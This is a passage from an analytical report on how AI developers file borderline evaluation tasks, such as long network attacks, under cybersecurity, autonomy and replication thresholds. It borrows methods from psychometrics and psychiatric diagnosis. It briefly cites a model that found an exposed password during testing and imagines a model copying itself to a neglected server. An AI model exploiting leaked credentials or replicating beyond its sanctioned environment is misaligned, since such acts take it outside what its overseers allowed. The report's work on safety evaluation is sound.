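Only the mathematics subscore was worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues also divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent short forms, each with 10 questions from each subject. Of the candidates who scored in the bottom quarter in science on one form, 34 per cent scored above the bottom quarter on the second form and 49 per cent did so on the third. OpenAI's Cyber Range has only 15 scenarios, so a subscore for its evasion scenarios alone would be even less reliable.

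Expert agreement doesn't guarantee that categories are separate. A committee divided digital literacy into seven areas for a test called iSkills, but the results showed only one underlying ability, so the test reports a single score.

A compromise is to combine the subscore with the total. One imaginary candidate scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, far below the average of 19.4, but had a nearly average total. Her estimated true score in mathematics was 13.1 based on the subscore alone and 18.3 based on the total alone. The best combination of the two gave about 14.4. For all four subjects, combined estimates were more accurate on average than estimates from either source alone. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly uses AI models' results in other domains to improve each domain score, and finds this more reliable than scoring each domain separately.

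Safety testers should be cautious about this method because it reduces average error across all test-takers, while a threshold is supposed to catch unusual ones. If a developer trained a model mainly to hack, the model might have a mediocre total and an exceptional cybersecurity score, and a combined estimate would pull the cybersecurity score down. Haberman's test shows when a category score is too noisy to trust by itself, but that doesn't by itself justify dropping the category's threshold.

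### Do AI abilities rise together?

Whether cybersecurity and autonomy need separate scores depends partly on how strongly those abilities correlate in AI models. No study here measures correlations between the safety frameworks' categories, but several measure correlations between ordinary benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that does well in one area therefore usually does well in the others.

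These figures can't be compared directly with Sinharay's limit of 0.85, because measurement error lowers them. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both benchmarks had a reliability of 0.9, the correlation of 0.68 would rise to 0.76, and separate scores could be useful. If both had a reliability of 0.8, it would rise to the limit of 0.85.

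*Factor analysis* looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one general factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also found a single dominant dimension in a recent set of frontier models, which accounted for 79.4 per cent. In an earlier study, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent.

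The choice of benchmarks can change these results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the main dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But one of the five, the coding test HumanEval, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not included. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, attributes disagreements between factor studies to differences in the models and benchmarks they used.

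Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker general dimension, accounting for about half the variation, and a possible second one. Models high on the second dimension did well at tasks that take many steps and use tools, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name. The second dimension was only borderline significant, but it resembles long-range autonomy more than any other category in the frameworks. If it is real, a general capability score could miss the ability that OpenAI had trouble measuring.

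Mixing old and new models also inflates correlations. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so two unrelated skills can appear closely linked if both improved over those years. Suppose each skill is the sum of general progress and an independent part with a variance of 1. If general progress has a variance of 4 across many generations of models, the skills correlate at 0.80. If it has a variance of only 0.25, as it might among models released close together, they correlate at 0.20. A developer deciding whether its latest model has crossed a threshold usually needs to know about differences among models released close together.

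Epoch also asks why the general dimension exists. Models might have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers might be training many separate abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But under the second explanation, a developer that trained a model heavily on hacking could raise its cybersecurity score without changing its other scores much, and the old correlations would no longer predict that score.

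### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues rate each task on 18 scales instead of giving it one label. Each scale in their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

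Each scale has a written guide with examples for every level. Five people used the guides to rate a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually good enough. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final ratings. GPT-4o rated the whole collection, and on the sample its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those final ratings.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, measured only on questions where no other demand is higher. Testers can compare the resulting profile of abilities with a task's demands. For example, if a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. This reasoning is non-compensatory, because the model's spare ability on the third scale doesn't make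 up for the shortfall on the second.

Changing the mix of easy and hard questions affects such a profile much less than it affects an average score. Llama-3.1-405B scored 62 per cent on the questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If testers repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3. Moving a few hard tasks into or out of a category should therefore matter less if the threshold depends on a demand level rather than an average score.

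ADeLe also predicts individual results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, all now well behind the frontier, and trained a separate predictor for each one. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50. The predictors averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds but scored 0.79 on new tasks. The ADeLe predictors' drop to 0.75 on new benchmarks suggests that the scales miss some of what makes an unfamiliar benchmark difficult.

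The current scales are not ready for threshold decisions. None of them covers hacking, concealment or acting without human direction, and the questions involve little interaction with an environment. Developers could add scales for these skills, and Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the method to traits that affect safety. A network attack might then have a demand of 4 for hacking, 4 for autonomy and 1 for concealment, so nobody would have to choose a single category for it.

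Demand ratings would leave some ambiguity. When a task's hacking and autonomy demands are equally high, the result counts toward the model's estimated ability on both scales, so a model that fails only because it can't plan will also get a lower estimate for hacking. Testers would still need some tasks where hacking is clearly the hardest part and others where autonomy is.

### Where the comparison with human exams breaks down

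Most psychometric methods need many test-takers. Gao and colleagues cite research recommending at least 500 for diagnostic models. By comparison, ADeLe's tests covered 15 AI models, and two of the factor studies above covered 19 and 156. Running one model hundreds of times gives a more precise estimate of its success rate but adds no information about how skills vary between models.

AI models are also not a random sample of any stable population. Many are versions of one another, trained on overlapping data, so results from 156 models may provide much less information than results from 156 unrelated people. Benchmark results tend to cover the models that attract the most interest.

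Reliability also depends on the sample, because it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose a test's typical error is 5 percentage points. Among a broad set of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, its reliability is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. Among a few leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points, it falls to 0.50, though the test is no less precise. A cybersecurity score could therefore pass Haberman's test on a public leaderboard and fail it among the models close to a threshold. ADeLe largely avoids this problem, since it estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone.

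Models can also solve the same task in different ways. A Q-matrix gives each item a single row of required skills, which applies to every test-taker. But a model trained on the solution to a hacking task may need no hacking skill to solve it, and a model whose software keeps a plan for it needs less autonomy. The correct row can therefore change with the model and the test set-up.

Training can change a model's skills between one test and the next, whereas an exam board can usually assume that this year's candidates resemble last year's. A developer that has just trained its model on thousands of simulated network attacks would need to check whether its cybersecurity tasks still measure anything more general than practice at those attacks.

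## What does clinical classification teach about overlapping categories?

Psychometric methods can show that a task requires two skills, but someone must still decide which categories the result counts toward. Doctors face a similar decision when a patient's symptoms fit two diagnoses. Psychiatrists face it most often, because few psychiatric disorders have a laboratory test that could confirm the diagnosis, and they have tried several ways of handling it.

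In this comparison, the AI model is the patient, a capability category is a diagnosis, and a borderline task is a symptom that could count toward two diagnoses.

### Letting one diagnosis override another

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis. Most entries also contain an *exclusion rule*, which forbids the diagnosis if the patient has some other disorder. *The conceptual evolution of exclusion rules in the DSM* (Cooper, 2026) explains why the manual needs them. A person might have schizophrenia, symptoms of anorexia that come from their delusions, and depression. Without a rule, one clinician would make three diagnoses and another only one. The first two editions gave little guidance on such cases, and clinicians often disagreed.

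DSM-III (1980) had exclusion rules for 60 per cent of its disorders. Most of them followed a hierarchy, with organic disorders (those with a physical cause) at the top, then schizophrenia, then mood disorders, then anxiety disorders. The idea was that a higher disorder can produce the symptoms of lower ones, but not the reverse. If a patient had panic attacks only while depressed, the clinician diagnosed depression alone.

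DSM-III did not apply the hierarchy consistently. For instance, schizophrenia ruled out a diagnosis of agoraphobia but not one of social phobia.

Boyd and colleagues (1984) tested the hierarchy by checking which disorders occurred together in interviews with 11,519 members of the public, without applying the exclusion rules. Having a dominant disorder greatly increased the odds of having the one it was supposed to exclude, as the hierarchy predicts. But having any disorder increased the odds of having almost any other, including pairs that DSM-III treated as unrelated. The rules ruled out some of these overlapping diagnoses and allowed others, without much evidence for the difference.

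The next edition, in 1987, dropped many of the rules that had stopped clinicians from diagnosing anxiety disorders alongside mood disorders. One rule it kept barred clinicians from diagnosing generalized anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent, uncontrollable worry, if the worry occurred only during a mood disorder.

Zimmerman and Chelminski (2003), in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Patients With Major Depression*, examined the patients this rule excluded. Of 332 outpatients with major depression, 20.5 per cent also qualified for the anxiety diagnosis, but 34.3 per cent would have without the exclusion rule. The excluded patients closely resembled those with the diagnosis. They scored 65.7 on a worry questionnaire, compared with 68.1 for the diagnosed patients and 55.9 for the rest, and nearly all wanted treatment for their anxiety.

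DSM-5 removed the rule in 2013. Cooper cites a study in which this change raised the estimated share of people who have the disorder at some point in their lives by 37 per cent. DSM-5 also let clinicians diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in people with autism. The earlier ban on doing so had limited autistic patients' access to treatment, because insurers often refused to pay for treating their ADHD symptoms.

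Cooper distinguishes three reasons for having an exclusion rule, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

| Reason for the rule | Example from psychiatry | Possible counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| The second condition is part of the first | A depressive episode in someone with bipolar disorder | Finding a flaw is one step in taking over a network, so testers don't count it as a second success |
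| Nobody can reliably detect the second condition when the first is present | Delusions in someone whose intellectual disability makes conversation difficult | Testers can't judge a model's stealth if it failed before it met any monitoring |
| A second label has no practical use | Hospital punched cards with room for one diagnosis | A results database that allows one category per task |

The third kind of reason depends on circumstances, so a rule based on it should be dropped when they change. Cooper suggests that the manual give the reason for each rule so readers know when they can ignore the rule. OpenAI gave no reason for excluding tracked capabilities from its replication category, which is partly why the clause is so hard to interpret.

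The right number of exclusion rules also depends on which mistake is worse. Researchers who study the causes of one disorder want to be sure that all their subjects have it, so they use many rules and accept missing some cases. Researchers who measure how common disorders are worry more about missing cases, and some ignore the rules. A developer deciding on safeguards is closer to the second group, since wrongly excluding a result could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

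### Making a category for the mixed case

Psychiatrists have also created separate diagnoses for patients who fall between two others. *Schizoaffective disorder* is for people who have both the psychotic symptoms of schizophrenia and major episodes of depression or mania. A DSM-5 working group proposed *mixed anxiety-depressive disorder* for people who had symptoms of both anxiety and depression but did not qualify for a full diagnosis of either.

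*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports how well clinicians at 11 academic centres agreed on these and other diagnoses. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any previous diagnosis. The trials included patients with several disorders or an unclear picture, whom earlier trials had often left out. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa and called values of 0.40 or more good and values below 0.20 unacceptable.

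Each result in the table comes from a single site. The last column, calculated from the previous two, shows how often a second clinician would make the same diagnosis as the first if the first had made it.

| Diagnosis and site | Kappa | Share of the clinic's patients with the diagnosis | Chance that the second clinician agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Houston | 0.69 | 42% | 82% |
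| Schizophrenia, Toronto | 0.50 | 37% | 69% |
| Schizoaffective disorder, Toronto | 0.50 | 18% | 59% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 36% | 52% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 0.20 | 20% | 36% |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, Los Angeles | −0.04 | 10% | 6% |

Clinicians agreed on schizoaffective disorder as well as they did on schizophrenia at the same hospital, so a mixed category can be about as reliable as one of the categories it lies between. But clinicians agreed on mixed anxiety-depressive disorder little or no more often than chance would produce, with a kappa of −0.004 across both adult sites and 0.05 across two children's sites.

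This failure may not mean that a mixed category is a bad idea. *The relevance of 'mixed anxiety and depression' as a diagnostic category* points out that nobody had used the new criteria in a study before the trials. But the diagnosis was also inherently difficult, because clinicians had to distinguish it from both depression and anxiety, and they already agreed poorly on those two diagnoses. A mixed category replaces one disputed boundary with two. DSM-5 left the diagnosis out.

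DSM-IV required mood episodes for a "substantial" part of the illness to diagnose schizoaffective disorder. *Reducing the Diagnostic Heterogeneity of Schizoaffective Disorder* attributes much of the disagreement about the diagnosis to that word. One research interview defined it as at least 30 per cent of the illness, while DSM-5 requires more than half. A number makes the boundary clearer, but the choice of number can exclude about a third of the cases. Of 62 patients in that study with the DSM-IV diagnosis, only 42 also met the DSM-5 criteria.

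A developer could likewise create an autonomous cyberattack category for tasks like The Last Ones. The schizoaffective example suggests that this category would need a specific entry rule, such as a minimum number of consecutive steps without human help. A category for tasks that show "some hacking and some autonomy" would probably fail, as mixed anxiety-depressive disorder did.

The trials also show how a second label can go unrecorded. Regier and colleagues describe a patient who meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, while the other thinks PTSD explains everything. Their agreement on PTSD alone fits the results from Houston, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. Two testers might similarly agree that a long network attack belongs under cybersecurity, while only one also records it under autonomy. High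 agreement on cybersecurity would then not show whether testers agree on autonomy.

Critics attacked the trials for their low kappas, especially the 0.28 for major depression across four adult sites. Separate interviews probably explain much of this, since a patient may give two clinicians different answers. When pairs rated the same interview, Zimmerman and Chelminski's trained interviewers reached 0.91 for major depression. *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, which also used joint ratings, found 0.79 for schizoaffective disorder and 0.85 for schizophrenia. If two testers labelled the same transcript of a model's attack, their agreement would probably overstate how often two teams would agree after running the test independently.

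### Giving several diagnoses at once

With fewer exclusion rules, clinicians give many patients more than one diagnosis, which is called *comorbidity*. Alvan Feinstein introduced the term in 1970 for a distinct additional illness alongside the one being studied. Psychiatrists now use it for almost any pair of diagnoses. In the US National Comorbidity Survey, 51 per cent of people with major depression also had an anxiety disorder, and only 26 per cent had no other mental disorder.

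Multiple diagnoses preserve information that a hierarchy discards, and a second diagnosis can alert a doctor to symptoms that need their own treatment. But critics argue that comorbidity is partly an artefact of the manual. Their case has several parts:

- DSM-III's designers followed an unwritten rule that one symptom should not appear under two disorders. They therefore left anxiety out of the criteria for depression, although depressed people are often anxious, and a clinician who wants to record the anxiety may need a second diagnosis.
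- Each edition has tended to divide disorders more finely. If a new boundary does not exist in nature, more patients will fall on both sides of it.
- The manual has fewer hierarchical rules than before, so symptoms that clinicians once saw as part of schizophrenia or depression can now earn a separate diagnosis.
- Checklists have replaced descriptions of each illness as a whole, which encouraged clinicians to look for the one diagnosis that fitted best.

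*Psychiatric comorbidity: fact or artifact?* (2015) adds that lowering the number of symptoms required for a diagnosis can have the same effect. For example, DSM-5 requires three symptoms for anorexia, down from four in the previous edition.

Some disorders shared symptoms despite the rule against it, which creates comorbidity in another way. Four of the six symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder are also among the nine symptoms of major depression. If all the symptoms were independent and equally common, the number of anxiety symptoms a person had would still correlate with the number of depressive symptoms at about 0.54, because four symptoms count toward both.

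The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. If cybersecurity and autonomy each have ten tasks and share four of them, the two scores will correlate at 0.40 even if success on each task is independent of success on the others. A developer that files tasks under both categories can't use the correlation as evidence that the two abilities are related. It would need to check this on the tasks the categories don't share.

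Comorbidity can still be real. People can have two unrelated illnesses, and the excluded patients in Zimmerman and Chelminski's study had more anxiety than other depressed patients. *Psychiatric comorbidity: a concept in need of a theory* (2023) nevertheless argues for a return to a more hierarchical system, because long lists of diagnoses break up a patient's difficulties and make them harder to understand. A simpler list is easier to use, but the history of the anxiety rule suggests that it can make clinicians miss people who need help.

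As a compromise, Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, and his colleagues treated multiple diagnoses as descriptions and warned against assuming that each one reflected a separate illness. Similarly, a model that crosses two thresholds because of one long attack may not have shown two independent dangers. If a developer split cybersecurity into three categories, the same model might cross three thresholds without being any more dangerous. The number of thresholds a model crosses is therefore a poor measure of its overall risk.

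### Keeping a network and a list

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) must produce statistics that count each case only once, such as the number of deaths from each cause. *Rare diseases in ICD11* explains that the previous version, ICD-10, therefore gave each disease only one place. If a disease affected two body systems, ICD-10 gave one system priority and listed the disease in that system's chapter, with a note in the other system's chapter directing readers to the right code.

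ICD-11 can record a disease under several broader headings, or "parents", but counts it under only one. Its underlying database, the *Foundation*, is a network in which an endocrine disease that is also a developmental anomaly appears under both headings. For counting, the classifiers derive a simpler list from the network, a process called *linearization*. According to *ICD-11: an international classification of diseases for the twenty-first century*, they decide which diseases to include, how finely to divide them, and which single place each will have. The resulting list has no overlaps, and leftover headings such as "other" ensure that every case fits somewhere.

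Several lists can come from one network. The main list is for statistics on deaths and illness, and others are for primary care and dermatology. A disease may have a different place in each list, but software can translate between them because they all come from the same network.

This is probably the most useful of the four devices for AI developers, because it lets them record every category a task belongs to without counting the task twice in totals. A developer could link a long network attack to both cybersecurity and autonomy, count it once in an overall average, and consider it under both thresholds.

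*The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* describes a "shoreline" below which diseases have no separate entries in the main statistical list. Rare or very specific diseases stay in the network but are counted under a leftover heading in the statistics. A safety committee that saw only the summary list could miss unusual tasks in the same way. The evidence for this device is also thinner than for the others, because these papers describe a sensible design but don't test whether it leads to better decisions.

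### Can dimensions replace categories?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by replacing diagnoses with scales. The best-known proposal is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* describes how HiTOP's designers group symptoms that tend to occur together, then combine those groups into larger ones, up to six broad "spectra" and possibly one general factor. A patient gets a profile of severities instead of a list of disorders marked present or absent. The profile resembles ADeLe's ratings of AI tasks.

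The case for scales is strongest where the data show no natural dividing line. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* discusses the field trials that set the DSM-IV thresholds for childhood behaviour disorders. Researchers plotted the number of symptoms against the child's level of impairment, hoping to find the point where a disorder began. The plots were almost always straight lines, so each extra symptom added about the same amount of impairment and no number stood out as a threshold.

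Scales might also help doctors choose treatments. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* suggests that a depressed person whose main problem is lethargy may need different therapy from one who is socially detached. But *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* reports no conclusive evidence so far that HiTOP improves patients' outcomes. Funding in much of the world depends on ICD codes, so HiTOP's supporters have built a tool that translates HiTOP profiles into categories.

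Cooper's more basic objection is that people using a scale must still decide what counts as one thing. If someone with schizophrenia rarely smiles, a clinician must decide whether that is a symptom of the psychosis, a loss of pleasure, or both. Similarly, a tester rating how much autonomy a task requires must decide whether recovering from a failed exploit counts as autonomy or as hacking skill.

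A profile also doesn't determine what to do. *Rational decision making in medicine* observes that doctors must make a yes-or-no decision about treatment using evidence that comes in degrees. A developer could apply some safeguards gradually, for example by giving more customers access over time. But it still has to decide whether to release a model at all, so even a perfect set of scales would need a cutoff.

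### Setting the cut by its costs

If nature doesn't supply a cut, the consequences of a mistake can. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed the standard method in medicine, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The probability at which the two are equal is the *treatment threshold*:

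P = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment is justified once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80 per cent. This fits medical practice, where doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

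For an AI model, B is the harm that safeguards would prevent if the model is dangerous, and H is the loss from applying them to a model that isn't. OpenAI's framework covers harms so severe that B could be far greater than H. In that case, a developer should apply safeguards even when the probability of danger is fairly small. This supports OpenAI's policy of treating a model as High in cybersecurity once the company can no longer rule out that level of capability.

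Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended the method to cases where the doctor could order another test. This gives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and act on the result.

Suppose again that B is 9 and H is 1. An autonomy evaluation catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, and the burden of running it is 0.05 on the same scale. The thresholds are then about 2 and 47 per cent. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 30 per cent is between them, so it should run the evaluation and follow the result.

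If no good evaluation exists, the single threshold of 10 per cent applies, and the same developer should add the safeguards rather than wait for a test. On these invented numbers, OpenAI's lack of a robust autonomy test would have been a reason to apply misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, unless the company thought long-range autonomy very unlikely.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the formula when the outcome is part of the definition of the disease, because the formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcome are independent. For example, when a drug is meant to stop a blood clot from coming back, the "disease" is the event the drug should prevent. In such cases, doctors should compare the risk of the event with the harm of the drug divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents 80 per cent of new clots but causes an equally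 serious bleed in 2 per cent of patients, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5 per cent.

Google's categories create a similar problem because they define a critical level partly by expected harm. A committee would count the harm twice if it estimated whether a model had reached that level, then weighed the expected harm again when choosing safeguards. OpenAI's categories describe abilities, so they fit the original formula better.

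### Who chooses the label, and who pays for it?

In medicine, a committee writes the diagnostic criteria, a clinician rather than the patient applies them, and the patient can ask for a second opinion. An AI developer defines its own categories, builds or selects many of the tasks, assigns the results to them, and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. The developer also faces delayed releases and extra security work if the model has crossed. Medicine has similar pressures, as the insurers' treatment of ADHD shows, but one party rarely makes so many of the decisions.

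Medicine and AI also differ in who bears the harms and who gets the benefits. A patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, so one person can weigh B against H. With safeguards on a dangerous AI model, the developer bears most of H and the public gets most of B. Suppose B is 9 and H is 1, but the developer would suffer only one ninth of the harm that safeguards prevent. For the developer, B is then 1, and its threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Even an honest developer that considered only its own interests would wait for much stronger evidence than the public would want.

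Psychiatrists can also correct a bad rule more easily than AI developers can. Boyd and colleagues had data on thousands of people, and Zimmerman and Chelminski could compare excluded patients with diagnosed ones on family history, daily functioning and the treatment they wanted. Even so, the rule that hid anxiety in depressed patients lasted 33 years. Developers have only a few models near any threshold, and severe harms are too rare to show which classifications were wrong.

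## How should a borderline task be filed and reported?

No developer seems to have published a full procedure for filing borderline tasks, but the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) each cover parts of one. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its report mostly describes what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that the Code is voluntary.

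The table sets out a possible procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole. The last column shows the parts that go beyond both bodies and are inferred from research on labelling, exams and diagnosis.

| Step | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive categories from threat models | Requires risk scenarios | Suggests mapping threat models to tests | Using the map to label each task |
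| Write inclusion and exclusion rules, with examples | Nothing specific | Suggests stating what a threat model covers | Rules for single tasks |
| Label tasks before results are known | Nothing specific | Some developers register methods in advance | Registering labels too |
| Allow several labels | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | The whole step |
| Use independent labellers and a named person to settle disputes | Requires clear responsibilities | Describes separate teams, reviewers and an accountable decision-maker | Two labellers for each task, and an arbiter for labels |
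| Give tasks that fit nowhere an owner | Requires a search for further risks | Some developers look for emerging risks | The owner |
| Test every capability named in a combined threshold | Requires measurable risk tiers | Nothing specific | A separate test for each capability |
| Publish changes of label | Requires a changelog for the framework | Nothing specific | A changelog for tasks |

### Writing the rules

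A developer can use a threat model to justify each label. The developer lists the steps by which a harm could happen and the capability each step needs, then labels a task with every category whose steps the task tests. Meta's framework comes close to this by linking each harmful outcome to a scenario and then to "enabling capabilities", as Jackson and colleagues show. For large-scale automated fraud, these capabilities include using web tools and carrying out long plans, so a planning test could count toward Meta's cyber assessment even if it involved no hacking.

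Most companies would have to do more work first. Jackson and colleagues find that industry cyber thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends updating threat models continuously, so some labels will need to change too.

A threat model still leaves close cases, so each category needs written rules. Social engineering shows why. The Forum lists it among the skills that cyber evaluations test, and Microsoft mentions it in its medium cyber threshold, but OpenAI includes it in the definition of long-range autonomy. A labeller who has only the category names could reasonably choose either. For long-range autonomy, the rules might be:

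- Include a task if success takes a long series of decisions and neither a person nor the surrounding software supplies the plan.
- Include it even if the model also needs hacking, persuasion or some other tracked skill.
- Exclude a task that takes a long time only because it repeats one step or runs slow programs.
- Example to include: a 32-step network attack in which the model keeps track of its own progress.
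- Example to exclude: the same attack with a complete plan in the instructions.

The last two examples are useful because they differ in only one respect. Each exclusion should also come with a reason, as Cooper suggests for diagnoses.

Labellers should apply the rules before the developer runs the model, so that the results can't influence the labels. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers document their questions, scoring and analysis plans in advance for a similar reason. It adds that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so registering plans in advance "may sometimes be undesirable".

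That justifies allowing corrections, but not skipping the first label. For runs like the one in which GPT-5.3-Codex found an exposed password, a developer could keep two labels, one for the task as designed and one for what the model did. Reviewers should examine successes as closely as failures.

### Assigning labels and settling disputes

A task should carry every label that the rules support. For example, in 2025 the Forum listed SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, as a test of autonomous capabilities. In 2026 it listed a version of the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, among the cyber benchmarks that its members cite. Both uses are reasonable, but a rule allowing only one category per task would force a developer to drop one.

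Giving a borderline task several labels preserves information about which skills it requires, as exam designers do with a Q-matrix. For totals, the developer can count the task once, under a primary label, as ICD-11 does with diseases. However, labellers may add labels freely to be safe. If nearly every task counts toward autonomy because it takes some unaided work, the autonomy score becomes a measure of general capability. The rules therefore need a minimum demand for each category, or ratings of how much each task demands, as in ADeLe.

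Two people should label each task without seeing each other's answers, and at least one should come from outside the team that built it. At ten minutes a task, labelling 100 tasks would take them about 33 hours combined, much less time than building a realistic network. The developer should report their agreement separately for the tasks that either person thought borderline, since the easy tasks would otherwise hide most of the disagreement.

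When people disagree about how to file a borderline task, one named person should decide and write down why. The Forum warns that spreading responsibility across teams can leave nobody accountable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that it was often unclear who had the final say on significant actions. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail.

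Anthropic says that officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which is close to the role needed here. But the officer also approves release decisions with the chief executive. It would be better for someone else to settle labels, because a person who must soon decide on a release will find it hard to ignore how a label would affect the schedule. The Forum describes a similar separation between the people who assess a model and those who make the final decision.

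Some results will fit no category, such as the earlier example of a model that copies itself to a neglected server. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The Code requires signatories to consider risks beyond the four it specifies and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that some developers do this kind of research.

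Such results need an owner, because otherwise nobody has to act on them. The owner should keep a list, present it to the safety committee with the other results, and propose a new category if several point to the same danger. The committee need not require safeguards for a new category immediately. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but did not trigger them automatically. A checkpoint would suit an ability that looks worrying but that nobody can yet measure well.

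### Combined thresholds and changes of label

If a safeguard depends on two capabilities, each needs its own test, with a level set in advance and some tasks in which that capability is clearly the hardest part. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was hard to settle largely because OpenAI had no robust test for one of the two capabilities. Under the Code, signatories must define measurable tiers for each specified risk, but a tier can be measurable overall while one of its parts is not.

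Some of the conditions may not be capabilities, such as the heavy reliance and wide access in Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI. For these, the company would need something like a current list of the systems the model can reach and the decisions people leave to it.

If no adequate test exists, the developer should say in advance whether it will assume that the model has the capability. A developer that assumes the capability is absent would have a reason to put off building the test. Assuming that it is present may impose safeguards that a harmless model doesn't need, but the developer can remove them by producing evidence that the model lacks the capability.

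Finally, the developer should publish changes of label. The Code requires each framework update to include a version number, a date and an account of how and why the framework changed. Without such a log, Stelling and colleagues explain, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic said it downgraded its policy's replication threshold because the capabilities at the level first chosen did not call for its next set of safeguards. But when version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations, the policy included no explanation, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The change may have been minor, since cyber had been under "active assessment" and was never a formal category, but readers had to guess the reason for it.

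The Code's changelog covers frameworks, not individual tasks. Signatories must describe their tests, tasks and scoring to the EU's AI Office, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could therefore spot a strange label, but might not learn that it had changed. A task changelog could give an anonymous task number, the old and new labels, the reason for the change, and the scores of current and earlier models under both labels. This would reveal little that could help an attacker or spoil the test.

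### Checking the decision under every defensible filing

These steps will reduce disagreement but not remove it. The developer should therefore recalculate the result under every filing that the written rules allow, to see whether the remaining disagreements matter.

Suppose a category has 12 core tasks, which everyone agrees belong there, and the model passes 8. Four more tasks are borderline, and the model passes 3 of them. Each borderline task can be included or left out, so there are 16 ways to file the four, which give the following pass rates.

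| Passed borderline tasks counted | Failed borderline task left out | Failed borderline task counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/12 (67%) | 8/13 (62%) |
| One | 9/13 (69%) | 9/14 (64%) |
| Two | 10/14 (71%) | 10/15 (67%) |
| Three | 11/15 (73%) | 11/16 (69%) |

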